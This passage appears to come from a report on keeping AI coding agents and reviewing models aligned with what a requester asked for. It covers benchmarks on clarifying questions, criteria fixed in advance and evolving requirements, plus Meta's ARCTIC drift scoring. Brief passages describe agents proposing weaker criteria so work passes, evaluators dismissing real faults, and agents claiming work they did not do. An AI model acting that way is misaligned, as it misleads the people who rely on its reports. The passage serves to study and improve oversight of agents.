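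Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent, giving both the same one-sentence request for the game maker. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it and one wall was too high to jump. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the agreement, because the three-agent system also had a planner, separate stages and an independent evaluator. The post reports no run of the same system without the agreement. It describes one game from each system, and Rajasekaran judged both.

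The two models also made their agreement without the requester. The request named four features, and the planner, which Rajasekaran had told to be ambitious, produced a specification with sixteen, including sound effects and AI-generated artwork. Rajasekaran wanted the larger scope, but if a requester hadn't, the evaluator would still have enforced features that nobody had asked for.

When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran removed the stages and the agreement before each one, and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. In a music program built this way, the evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, a feature the specification called for. A written specification can therefore give an evaluator something to check even without a negotiated agreement. But this does not show that the agreements had been useless, because the model, the structure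 and the application had all changed.

### Asking the requester

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested whether agents can find out what a client wants before they build it. The 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a client, played by another model that has the full requirements. When the agent decides it has asked enough, the researchers use the conversation to start two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the task counts as passed only if every test passes. In the other, it answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. The runs are separate so that these questions don't reveal requirements to the agent writing the code.

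The second run comes close to a direct look at an agent's task frame. Two models did all the tasks under three conditions.

| Model | What it had | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The request only | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The request and the client's answers | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The full requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
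| GLM-5.3 Flash | The request only | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | The request and the client's answers | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | The full requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but the column for tasks passed exaggerates the effect because one unmet requirement fails the whole task. Some failures without questions were probably also like the shop's hidden test for a function called `price_label`. The tests require the software to accept particular inputs and produce particular outputs, and the agent was supposed to get some of those details from the client. But the understanding scores also rose, so the agents learned more than names and formats.

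Agents stopped asking questions too early. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request when the agent stopped. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, 2.8% to 6.4% of the agents' answers about it were wrong, and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete.

These misreadings often showed up in the code. Depending on the model, the code passed the tests for 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly, compared with 34% to 68% of those it had explained incorrectly. Having an agent explain the task before it starts might therefore expose some misreadings while they are still easy to correct. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they never returned the answers to the agent that wrote the code. A correct explanation does not guarantee correct code either. In one task, Luna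 explained that malformed data should cause an error, then wrote code that converted an invalid empty input into a valid one and reported nothing.

Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Their understanding scores also fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused superseded assumptions with current requirements. Agents may also ask fewer questions when they can always ask later.

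SWE-Clar measures how far the agent's frame is from the requester's. It doesn't include a reviewing model, which could misread the task in its own way. Its client always answers from a complete and consistent set of requirements, but real requesters often haven't decided what they want.

### Criteria fixed before anyone sees a solution

People who write criteria after seeing a solution may require its incidental choices, as the shop's developer did with `price_label`, or excuse its faults. Two projects from 2026 set the criteria first.

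For *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used interviews with more than 30 practitioners to draw up 100 problems in building web interfaces. For each problem, they worked out what a user must be able to do and marked the criteria for those steps as mandatory. Before any coding agent started work, two reviewers checked that every scored requirement followed unambiguously from the specification, and a third settled disagreements. An application succeeds if it runs and every core task meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall.

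Five models had an average task score of 87.69%, but only 51.52% of their applications succeeded. One finance dashboard scored 90.48% even though it turned a negative transfer into a positive one and offered it for confirmation. The strict shop's page could also load quickly and look good on a phone but show an outdated price, and the fault would barely lower its average score. If the requester says in advance which criteria are mandatory, the reviewer doesn't have to guess how much each one matters.

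The coding agents in JoyFrontBench saw the specification but not the criteria. This stopped them from tailoring their work to the criteria, but it also meant that agent and reviewer did not work from the same statement of the task. Qiao and colleagues did not compare these criteria with ones written after the work was done.

In *WorkRover*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate practice tasks for training office agents, which work across documents, spreadsheets and applications. Before looking at the reference solution, they derive an "evaluation contract" from the instructions and files that the agent will see. The contract lists the expected outcomes, the edits the agent may make, the material that must stay unchanged, the critical criteria and the evidence that counts. These items cover most of a task frame.

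The researchers then check that a grader built from the contract rejects the untouched starting files and deliberately wrong results, and accepts both the reference solution and other valid ones. This check would have exposed the shop's bad test, which would have rejected a valid solution with a different function name. When a task is defective, the researchers repair it without changing the contract, so the repair cannot redefine what counts as done. Their main experiments measure the repair method and the training, but do not compare contracts written before seeing a solution with those written after.

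Fixed criteria don't ensure consistent verdicts. JoyFrontBench's AI judge agreed with human judges on 83.47% of 726 criteria. In PersonaCodeBench, the same model voted three times on the same requirement and evidence, and its votes split in 15 of 109 decisions. In one PersonaCodeBench session, the model monitoring the work and the final grader had the same requirements but saw different evidence. The monitor marked three requirements as satisfied, and the grader marked all three as unmet.

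### When the task changes partway

Some of a task's requirements emerge only after work has begun. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in which a user refines a request over two to eight stages. The researchers classed 85 of the 147 groups of later requirements as dependent on information unavailable earlier in the session. They designed the stages themselves, so the share in real projects could be quite different.

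Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, always with the same final requirements and tests.

| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of what was failing | 64.1% |

This seems to conflict with SWE-Clar, where agents did better when they learned the requirements early, but those agents had to think of the right questions. In FeatureLoop, requirements arrived without the agent asking, and only if the software did not already meet them, so the agent also learned from each message that something was missing. In PersonaCodeBench, one model passed 20% of the tasks when it received all the user's added requirements in the first message and 19% when it received them gradually. The FeatureLoop result is no reason to put off settling the task, because the researchers had fixed all the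 requirements in advance and varied only when the agent received them.

The agents often damaged earlier work as they went on. Of the passed requirements that the researchers could recheck later, 11.4% failed. When agents received a report of a failed stage, they fully corrected it within two attempts only 15.4% of the time. After any change to the task, a reviewer should therefore check the work against the whole current task statement, not just the newest item.

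FeatureLoop adds requirements but never has the user withdraw one, so it leaves out the case where the shop's sales department agrees to old prices after all.

### Restating the case in hospitals

The closest human practice that researchers have tested is the handoff between hospital doctors at the end of a shift. In the I-PASS method, the departing doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions and what to watch for. The arriving doctor then restates the case, a step called "synthesis by receiver". The restatement is the kind of positive evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan describe.

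*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) reports that the first implementation of I-PASS, among doctors in training, was associated with 23% fewer medical errors and 30% fewer preventable adverse events. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (2016) instead reports 26% fewer errors in a large study of several children's inpatient units, from a starting rate of 24 errors per 100 admissions. A 23% reduction from that rate would leave about 18 or 19 errors per 100 admissions.

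The hospitals introduced training, the I-PASS format and an electronic tool together, so nobody knows how much the restatement contributed. Comparing error rates before and after also can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same period.

Better handoffs don't always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures were better 18 months after the programme began, but readmission rates did not change significantly. Readmissions have many causes besides a poor handoff, so the study may have been unable to detect a benefit.

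The comparison with AI agents is also limited because the arriving doctor restates the case to a colleague who knows the patient and can correct a mistake. If an agent and a reviewing model restate a task to each other, neither may know what the requester wanted. The arriving doctor also takes over the work, while a reviewing model only judges it.

### A protocol for the price page

These methods suggest a protocol of seven steps. The strict shop could use it as follows.

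The operator saves the requester's exact words, "The product page hangs when the price service is down", and gives them to both models. Before the agent edits anything, each model restates the task in a separate session, using the five parts of the task frame.

| Part | Acting agent | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Customers can use the page during an outage | Customers can use the page during an outage |
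| Scope | The product page | The product page and the checkout |
| Constraints | None given | None given |
| Permissions | Edit the website code | Edit the website code |
| Test of success | The page loads and shows the last saved price | The page loads and shows a notice instead of a price |

The operator then compares the answers part by part. They differ on scope and the test of success, so the requester is asked whether the checkout is part of this task and whether the page may show a saved price. The requester replies that the checkout is a separate matter and that the page must never show a possibly outdated price.

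The operator records this as version 1 of the task, together with the original request and four criteria, which the requester approves:

1. With the price service off, the product page loads within three seconds.
2. With the price service off, the page reads "price unavailable" and shows no saved price.
3. With the price service on, the page shows the current price.
4. The change leaves the checkout alone.

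Both models get version 1 before the agent starts. When the agent finishes, the reviewing model gets the request, the criteria and the diff, but not the agent's argument that customers are better off seeing yesterday's price. If the change shows a saved price, it fails the second criterion.

Later, the sales department accepts prices up to a day old. The operator issues version 2, in which the page shows a saved price if it is less than 24 hours old and otherwise shows "price unavailable". Both models receive the new version, and the reviewing model discards the old one and rechecks all four criteria.

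None of these studies tested the whole protocol. In the next table, "untested" means that none of them tested the step, though other researchers may have.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record the request word for word | Partly tested | Reviewers judged programs better with the description than without it, but the studies did not compare exact words with a summary |
| Have each model restate the task separately | Untested | Li and colleagues questioned agents about the task but did not use the answers to correct them |
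| Compare the five parts | Untested | The studies compared models' answers with a reference and not with each other |
| Take the differences to the requester | Partly tested | Questions to a simulated client helped, but agents chose them without seeing a second model's restatement |
| Fix a version with criteria | Partly tested | Full written requirements helped agents, but the studies did not compare early with late criteria |
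| Give the reviewer the request and criteria without the agent's justification | Partly tested | The request helped when it defined the fault, but the effect of withholding the justification alone is unknown |
| Reissue the statement after a change | Partly tested | Agents received new requirements in stages, but no requirement was withdrawn |

### How the protocol could go wrong

The most serious weakness is that both models may misread the request in the same way. If the reviewing model had also expected the last saved price, the comparison would have found no difference on that point, and nobody would have asked the requester about it. Version 1 might then have listed the saved price as a criterion, and a busy requester could have approved it without noticing.

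One safeguard would be to have each model quote the words of the request that support each entry. Nothing in the shop's request supports showing a saved price, so that entry would go to the requester even if the models agreed on it. Giving the reviewer the original request alongside the criteria may also make it easier to notice a criterion that doesn't follow from the request.

The requester's answers can also be wrong. SWE-Clar's simulated client was given the full requirements, yet about 300 of its 4,418 draft replies were wrong. A second model checked the drafts and got most of those corrected before the agent saw them, but a shop owner answering between other jobs has no such check.

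A list of criteria may also narrow the review. Song's Gemini reviewers found slightly more of the planted errors without the request, and Wynter's Haiku fixer repaired only the one faulty call the checker had listed. None of the shop's four criteria would catch a change that logged customers' names whenever the price service failed. The reviewing model could check the criteria first and then look for other faults in a second session without the list, although this would bring back some of the false alarms the list prevents.

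The wording of criteria can influence the acting agent too. Rajasekaran gave the builder and evaluator the same criteria for judging web designs and found that the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. But even the first drafts, made before the evaluator had given feedback, were better than those made without any criteria. These are one engineer's impressions, not measurements.

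Settling the task also takes time. Anthropic's post does not report how much of the extra cost came from negotiation. Suppose the protocol takes ten minutes of the requester's time on each of 100 tasks and prevents eight wrong changes. It saves time overall if a wrong change takes more than 125 minutes to fix. If the requester is needed only for the 25 tasks where the restatements differ, the threshold falls to about 31 minutes. The protocol is probably not worth running for a change to a button's colour.

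Finally, an agent that helps to write the criteria may make them easier to meet. It could propose that the price page passes if one function returns within three seconds, which is easier than making the whole page load in that time. A reviewing model might accept the weaker criterion. Rajasekaran's evaluator at first identified real problems but then dismissed them as unimportant, and it became stricter only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

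Small changes to the standard can have a large effect on the success rate. On JoyFrontBench's 30 public problems, 44.89% of applications succeeded when core tasks had to meet 90% of their criteria, and 58.22% of the same applications succeeded when the threshold was 75%. Under the protocol, the agent should therefore be free to propose extra criteria, but only the requester should be able to remove or weaken criteria.

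## Trials of methods that compare the finished work with the request

Many changes reach review without criteria agreed in advance. The reviewer then has to work out what the requester wanted and compare it with what the agent delivered to find the drift, which is the difference between the two.

### Four ways a change can match its issue

*Enhancing Pull Request Reviews* (Isik, Çaglar and Tüzün, 2025) sorts pull requests into four categories by how well they match the issue they are meant to resolve. Suppose the strict shop's issue requires that during an outage the product page load within three seconds and read "price unavailable".

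| Category | What the change does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Everything the issue asks and nothing unrelated | Adds the time limit and the notice |
| Missing | Only part of what the issue asks | Adds the time limit but leaves the price blank |
| Tangling | Everything the issue asks, plus unrelated changes | Adds the time limit and the notice, and redesigns the checkout |
| Missing and tangling | Only part of it, plus unrelated changes | Adds the time limit, leaves the price blank and redesigns the checkout |

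*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün, 2026) applied these labels to 194 pull requests from Transformers, a Python library for language models. Of these, 68.0% were exact, 16.5% missing, 13.4% tangling and 2.1% both missing and tangling. The project had merged 163 of the pull requests, including 40 that were not exact, so maintainers often accept a change that departs from its issue.

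Altunhan and colleagues labelled another 206 pull requests and found that people often disagree about the category. Two experienced raters gave the same label about 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.575. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

They then trained six models on labelled examples and tested them on 200 pull requests. The best model got 66% right, but 136 of the 200 were exact, so a model that always answered "exact" would have scored 68%. The best model also labelled 41 of the 64 mismatched pull requests as exact. All six models are more than two years old, and current ones may do much better.

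The best model seems to have relied mostly on the diff, rather than the request, to detect unrelated additions (tangling). Altunhan and colleagues estimated how much each piece of text affected the model's predictions, and for tangling the diff had about four times as much influence as the body of the issue. Whether a change is unrelated depends on the request in the issue, so the model may simply have learned to recognise changes that look scattered. When it predicted whether something was missing, the two texts had more equal influence.

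An issue is also an incomplete record of the request. One pull request in the study included tests that the project's guidelines require but its issue doesn't mention. A model without the guidelines could classify those tests as unrelated. Other issues refer to a research paper, or cover a feature needed in many places, where each pull request adds it to only one.

A reviewer can't tell from a label alone which lines are unrelated or what is missing. Kamalı and colleagues propose an agent that would mark the unrelated lines in the diff and list the missing parts, but they have not tested it.

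### How Meta's ARCTIC scores drift

Maddila and colleagues, who compared human and AI review comments at Meta, also describe ARCTIC (2026), a four-step system that gives each change a drift score.

1. **Infer the intent.** A model reads the developer's conversation with the agent, along with plans and linked documents, and lists the goals of the change. It does not see the code.
2. **Describe the code.** A model reads the diff and describes what the change does. It does not see the intent. Maddila and colleagues call this backtranslation, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back.
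3. **Compare.** A model checks the description against the goals.
4. **Score.** The result is a number from 0 (no drift) to 100, which falls into one of five categories from "perfect alignment" to "major drift".

Keeping the first two steps apart should prevent a model's reading of the intent from influencing its reading of the code, and vice versa. The following example and its score are invented to show how the method might treat the diff that shows a saved price if the strict shop had stated its rule in the conversation.

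| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Inferred intent | During an outage, the page loads within three seconds, reads "price unavailable" and never shows an old price |
| Description of the code | Limits the call to the price service to two seconds, then shows the last saved price |
| Comparison | The time limit serves the first goal; the notice is missing, and the page can show an old price |
| Score | 70, "significant drift" |

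Maddila and colleagues tested the first step on 121 AI-generated changes by comparing the inferred goals with a reference list. An agent that gathered its own context reached an F1 of 0.860, while a single prompt reached 0.844 with less than a sixth of the tokens. The agent's recall was 0.876, so it missed about one goal in eight. If the missed goal is the shop's rule about old prices, the later steps can't check the saved price against it.

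The trial of the drift score used 118 changes that people had also scored. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Category according to people | Changes | Placed in the same category by ARCTIC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 24 | 20 (83%) |
| Minor drift | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Moderate drift | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Significant drift | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| Major drift | 31 | 26 (84%) |

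ARCTIC put 64.4% of the changes in the right category, but its weighted kappa was 0.907. This version of kappa penalises an error by the square of its size, so a miss by two categories counts four times as much as a miss by one. The high value means most of ARCTIC's errors were small. Kappa also depends on the mix of changes, which the researchers balanced across the categories. If most changes at a company had moderate or significant drift, the same system would probably agree less well with people.

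Errors in the middle of the drift scale matter if changes with low drift scores can skip review. ARCTIC rated 45 of the 118 changes as having perfect alignment or minor drift. The published rates imply that people had rated at least 6 of those 45 as having moderate drift or worse.

### What happened when authors saw the score

Meta introduced ARCTIC in stages in spring 2026. Engineers could give the inferred intent a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 101 of 112 votes (90.2%) were positive. Engineers who didn't vote may have been less satisfied or may not have read the summary.

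To see whether the score affected authors' work, Maddila and colleagues sampled 247 pairs of consecutive versions of a change. They kept the 193 pairs in which the earlier version scored above 25 and the purpose stayed the same. Drift fell by an average of 11.82 points between versions, and it fell by 5.76 points more when the author had seen the score. That works out to an average fall of about 15 points for the 94 pairs whose author had seen the score and 9 points for the other 99.

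Authors chose whether to use the new interface that displayed the score. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or had changes that were easier to correct. The statistical evidence is also borderline. The reported p = 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. A second test, based on ranks and less sensitive to a few large drops, gave p = 0.063.

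Even if the effect is real, it is an effect on ARCTIC's own score. Authors who can see how a model rates their work may learn to satisfy the model, and people did not separately judge whether the later versions were closer to the request. Some of the fall in both groups is probably also due to chance, because a version that scores above 25 partly through scoring error will tend to score lower the next time.

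At least 193 of the 247 earlier versions (78%) scored above 25. Unless the selected pairs were unusual, either most changes at Meta noticeably depart from their purpose at first, or ordinary work tends to score too high.

Meta also let authors approve their own changes when ARCTIC's checks found little wrong. Authors self-reviewed 37% of the eligible changes. Meta attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but it undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Maddila and colleagues consider this acceptable for an early system.

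The difference in reverts is hard to interpret because the paper gives rates without the number of self-reviewed changes. A rate of 0.33% could mean as few as one revert in about 300 changes, which could easily be bad luck, or ten in about 3,000, which would be harder to dismiss. Since these changes had passed ARCTIC's checks, one would expect fewer reverts than usual, but they were reverted at twice the usual rate. A revert often means that something was wrong with a change, so the absence of defects may partly reflect how Meta attributes them.

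### When the agent's misreading becomes the intent

Even with the code hidden, ARCTIC's first step is exposed to the agent's misreading of the request. The conversation includes the agent's replies, and an agent that misread the request will have described its misreading there.

Suppose the strict shop's requester wrote only, "The product page hangs when the price service is down," and the agent replied, "I'll keep the page useful by showing the last saved price." A model reading this conversation could reasonably infer that the goal was to show the last saved price. The second model, reading the diff, would report that the page does this. The two descriptions would match, so the change might score 5, even though the shop would reject it.

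The comparison is then circular, because it measures the agent's work against the agent's own stated plan instead of the requester's intention. Such a score can still show that an agent failed to carry out its plan, but not that the plan was wrong.

The same risk applies if a system infers the intent from a title or summary that the agent wrote. The system would then detect drift where the agent claimed work it had not done, as Gong and colleagues found in some descriptions, but it would not detect that the agent had misread the request.

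Leaving out the agent's replies would avoid some of this, but a requester sometimes adopts an agent's proposal. If the shop's owner answered "yes, do that", the saved price became part of the request, and a system that ignored the proposal could not identify what "that" referred to. A safer rule might be to accept a goal from the agent only where the requester clearly agreed to it.

Showing the inferred intent to the requester is a better safeguard, since the requester can correct it before anyone relies on the score. Engineers at Meta usually voted to approve the summaries, which is mildly encouraging, though someone who only skims a fluent summary of the agent's plan might also approve it.

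Human scores may not reveal the problem either. If the people who scored the 118 changes learned the intent from the same conversations, they could have misread it in the same way, and ARCTIC's scores would have matched theirs because of the shared error.

### Specifications that copy the fault

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that models can make a similar mistake even when they have the correct request. In the study, models wrote formal specifications, which state what a program must do in a language precise enough for another program, the verifier, to try to prove that the code complies.

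The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. Three models received the problem's requirement and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for it. A specification that follows the requirement should make verification fail when the program is faulty.

The shop's function should return products below a given price, but a faulty version might also return products at exactly that price. A model might write any of these three specifications.

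| Specification | What it demands | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Every returned product costs less than the limit | Fails |
| Misled | Every returned product costs the limit or less | Passes |
| Weak | Every returned product is on the shop's list | Passes |

The misled specification describes what the code does as if that were what the shop wanted. The weak one is true but too vague to expose the fault.

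Wang and colleagues ran the specifications on test cases to sort them. The table shows the results for the 903 faulty programs.

| Model | Faithful | Misled | Weak | Failed, but not faithful | Unclassified | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 27 | 6 | 156 | 303 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 48 | 35 | 103 | 82 | 413 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 36 | 33 | 109 | 116 | 390 |

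Only about a quarter of the specifications were faithful. Between 3% and 5% were misled, but these accounted for 111 of the 185 cases in which a faulty program passed. The automatic sorting matched human judgement only moderately well. People who examined 150 of the specifications also found more misled than weak ones, 48 compared with 27.

Misled specifications were more common for the simplest programs, those without branches or loops; GPT-5.4-mini wrote them for 17 of 72. This may be because the verifier could rarely prove anything about the complicated programs, so few of those passed with any specification.

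The results for the 500 correct programs show that pass rate is a poor measure of success, because it favored the method that left out the requirement. The models' specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18.5% when they were also given the requirement. In one problem, the requirement built up a shape step by step, while the program computed its size with a single formula. GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification when it was given only the code, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition that the verifier could not connect to the formula.

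Wang and colleagues tried to keep the code from influencing the models by having them first work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone. This step alone raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680 across the three models. The models saw the code in the next stage, so it could still influence the final specification. Up to three rounds of repair then raised the number to 799. For GPT-5.5, however, the share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that further repairs may bring a specification closer to the faulty code.

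HoarePrompt, which stays in ordinary language, did much better than formal specifications. It has a model describe, step by step, what is true as the program runs, and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of faulty ones in a subset of 557. With formal specifications, GPT-5.5 got only about a quarter of the correct programs through the verifier. These results give some support to comparing descriptions in words, as ARCTIC does, although contest problems are small and their requirements are unusually clear. The models ran with their thinking mode off, so the results may understate what they can do.

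### Turning a long requirement into rules

When a task has a written requirement, a system can work out the task from that document without using the agent's words. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) tried this in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, using two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 to check security software for the WiFi in cars made by the Chinese company NIO.

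The first agent, ruleMiner, goes through the requirements sentence by sentence and extracts rules that code could be shown to break. It lists contradictory or vague statements separately as problems. Its output varied between runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so Zhou and colleagues ran it up to three times and merged the results. The second agent, codeAuditor, then searches the code for evidence that each rule is satisfied or broken, and does not accept a suggestive function name or comment as proof.

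For the strict shop, ruleMiner might turn a page of text about outages into the rule "When the price service does not answer, the page must not show a saved price." It would set aside "The page should feel fast" because no one could show that any code breaks it. Someone would then have to ask the shop what "fast" means.

In the study, ruleMiner reported 75 problems in 222 requirement items. One was a password rule that required uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but gave an example that did not meet them all. Nobody had noticed the mismatch for more than a year. A reviewer that followed the example would have judged the work by a different standard than one that followed the rule.

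In code that had already passed its earlier tests, codeAuditor reported eight rules that it found broken or could not confirm. One finding was a high-priority fault, which the developers fixed. Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms among the findings they checked by hand, though they describe a few as disputable because records linking requirements to code were missing. With at most eight findings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 37%. Zhou and colleagues did not measure recall, so the number of faults that codeAuditor missed is unknown.

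The separate list of problems was also useful in another case. One requirement was for the car's hotspot to switch off when the system was "not in use", but it didn't define the phrase. The code switched the hotspot off after certain kinds of local inactivity, while the requirement seemed to refer to inactivity across the whole system. codeAuditor reported a mismatch with high confidence, but ruleMiner had already marked the rule as uncertain. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the requirement, not the code, was at fault. Without ruleMiner's warning, a fixer might have rewritten the code to match one model's interpretation.

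Zhou and colleagues say that splitting the task reduces invented findings and makes the results easier to check. This is plausible, because a person can read a list of rules before anyone applies it. But they did not test a single model that checked the same code directly against the original text, so they did not measure the benefit of the intermediate rules.

The two systems also read the code differently. ARCTIC's second model describes the change without being told what matters to the requester, so a short description of a large change could leave out the one line that shows an old price. codeAuditor is given the rule and can search for that line, but it checks only the rules it receives, so it could miss the unrequested redesign of the checkout, which ARCTIC's description might mention.
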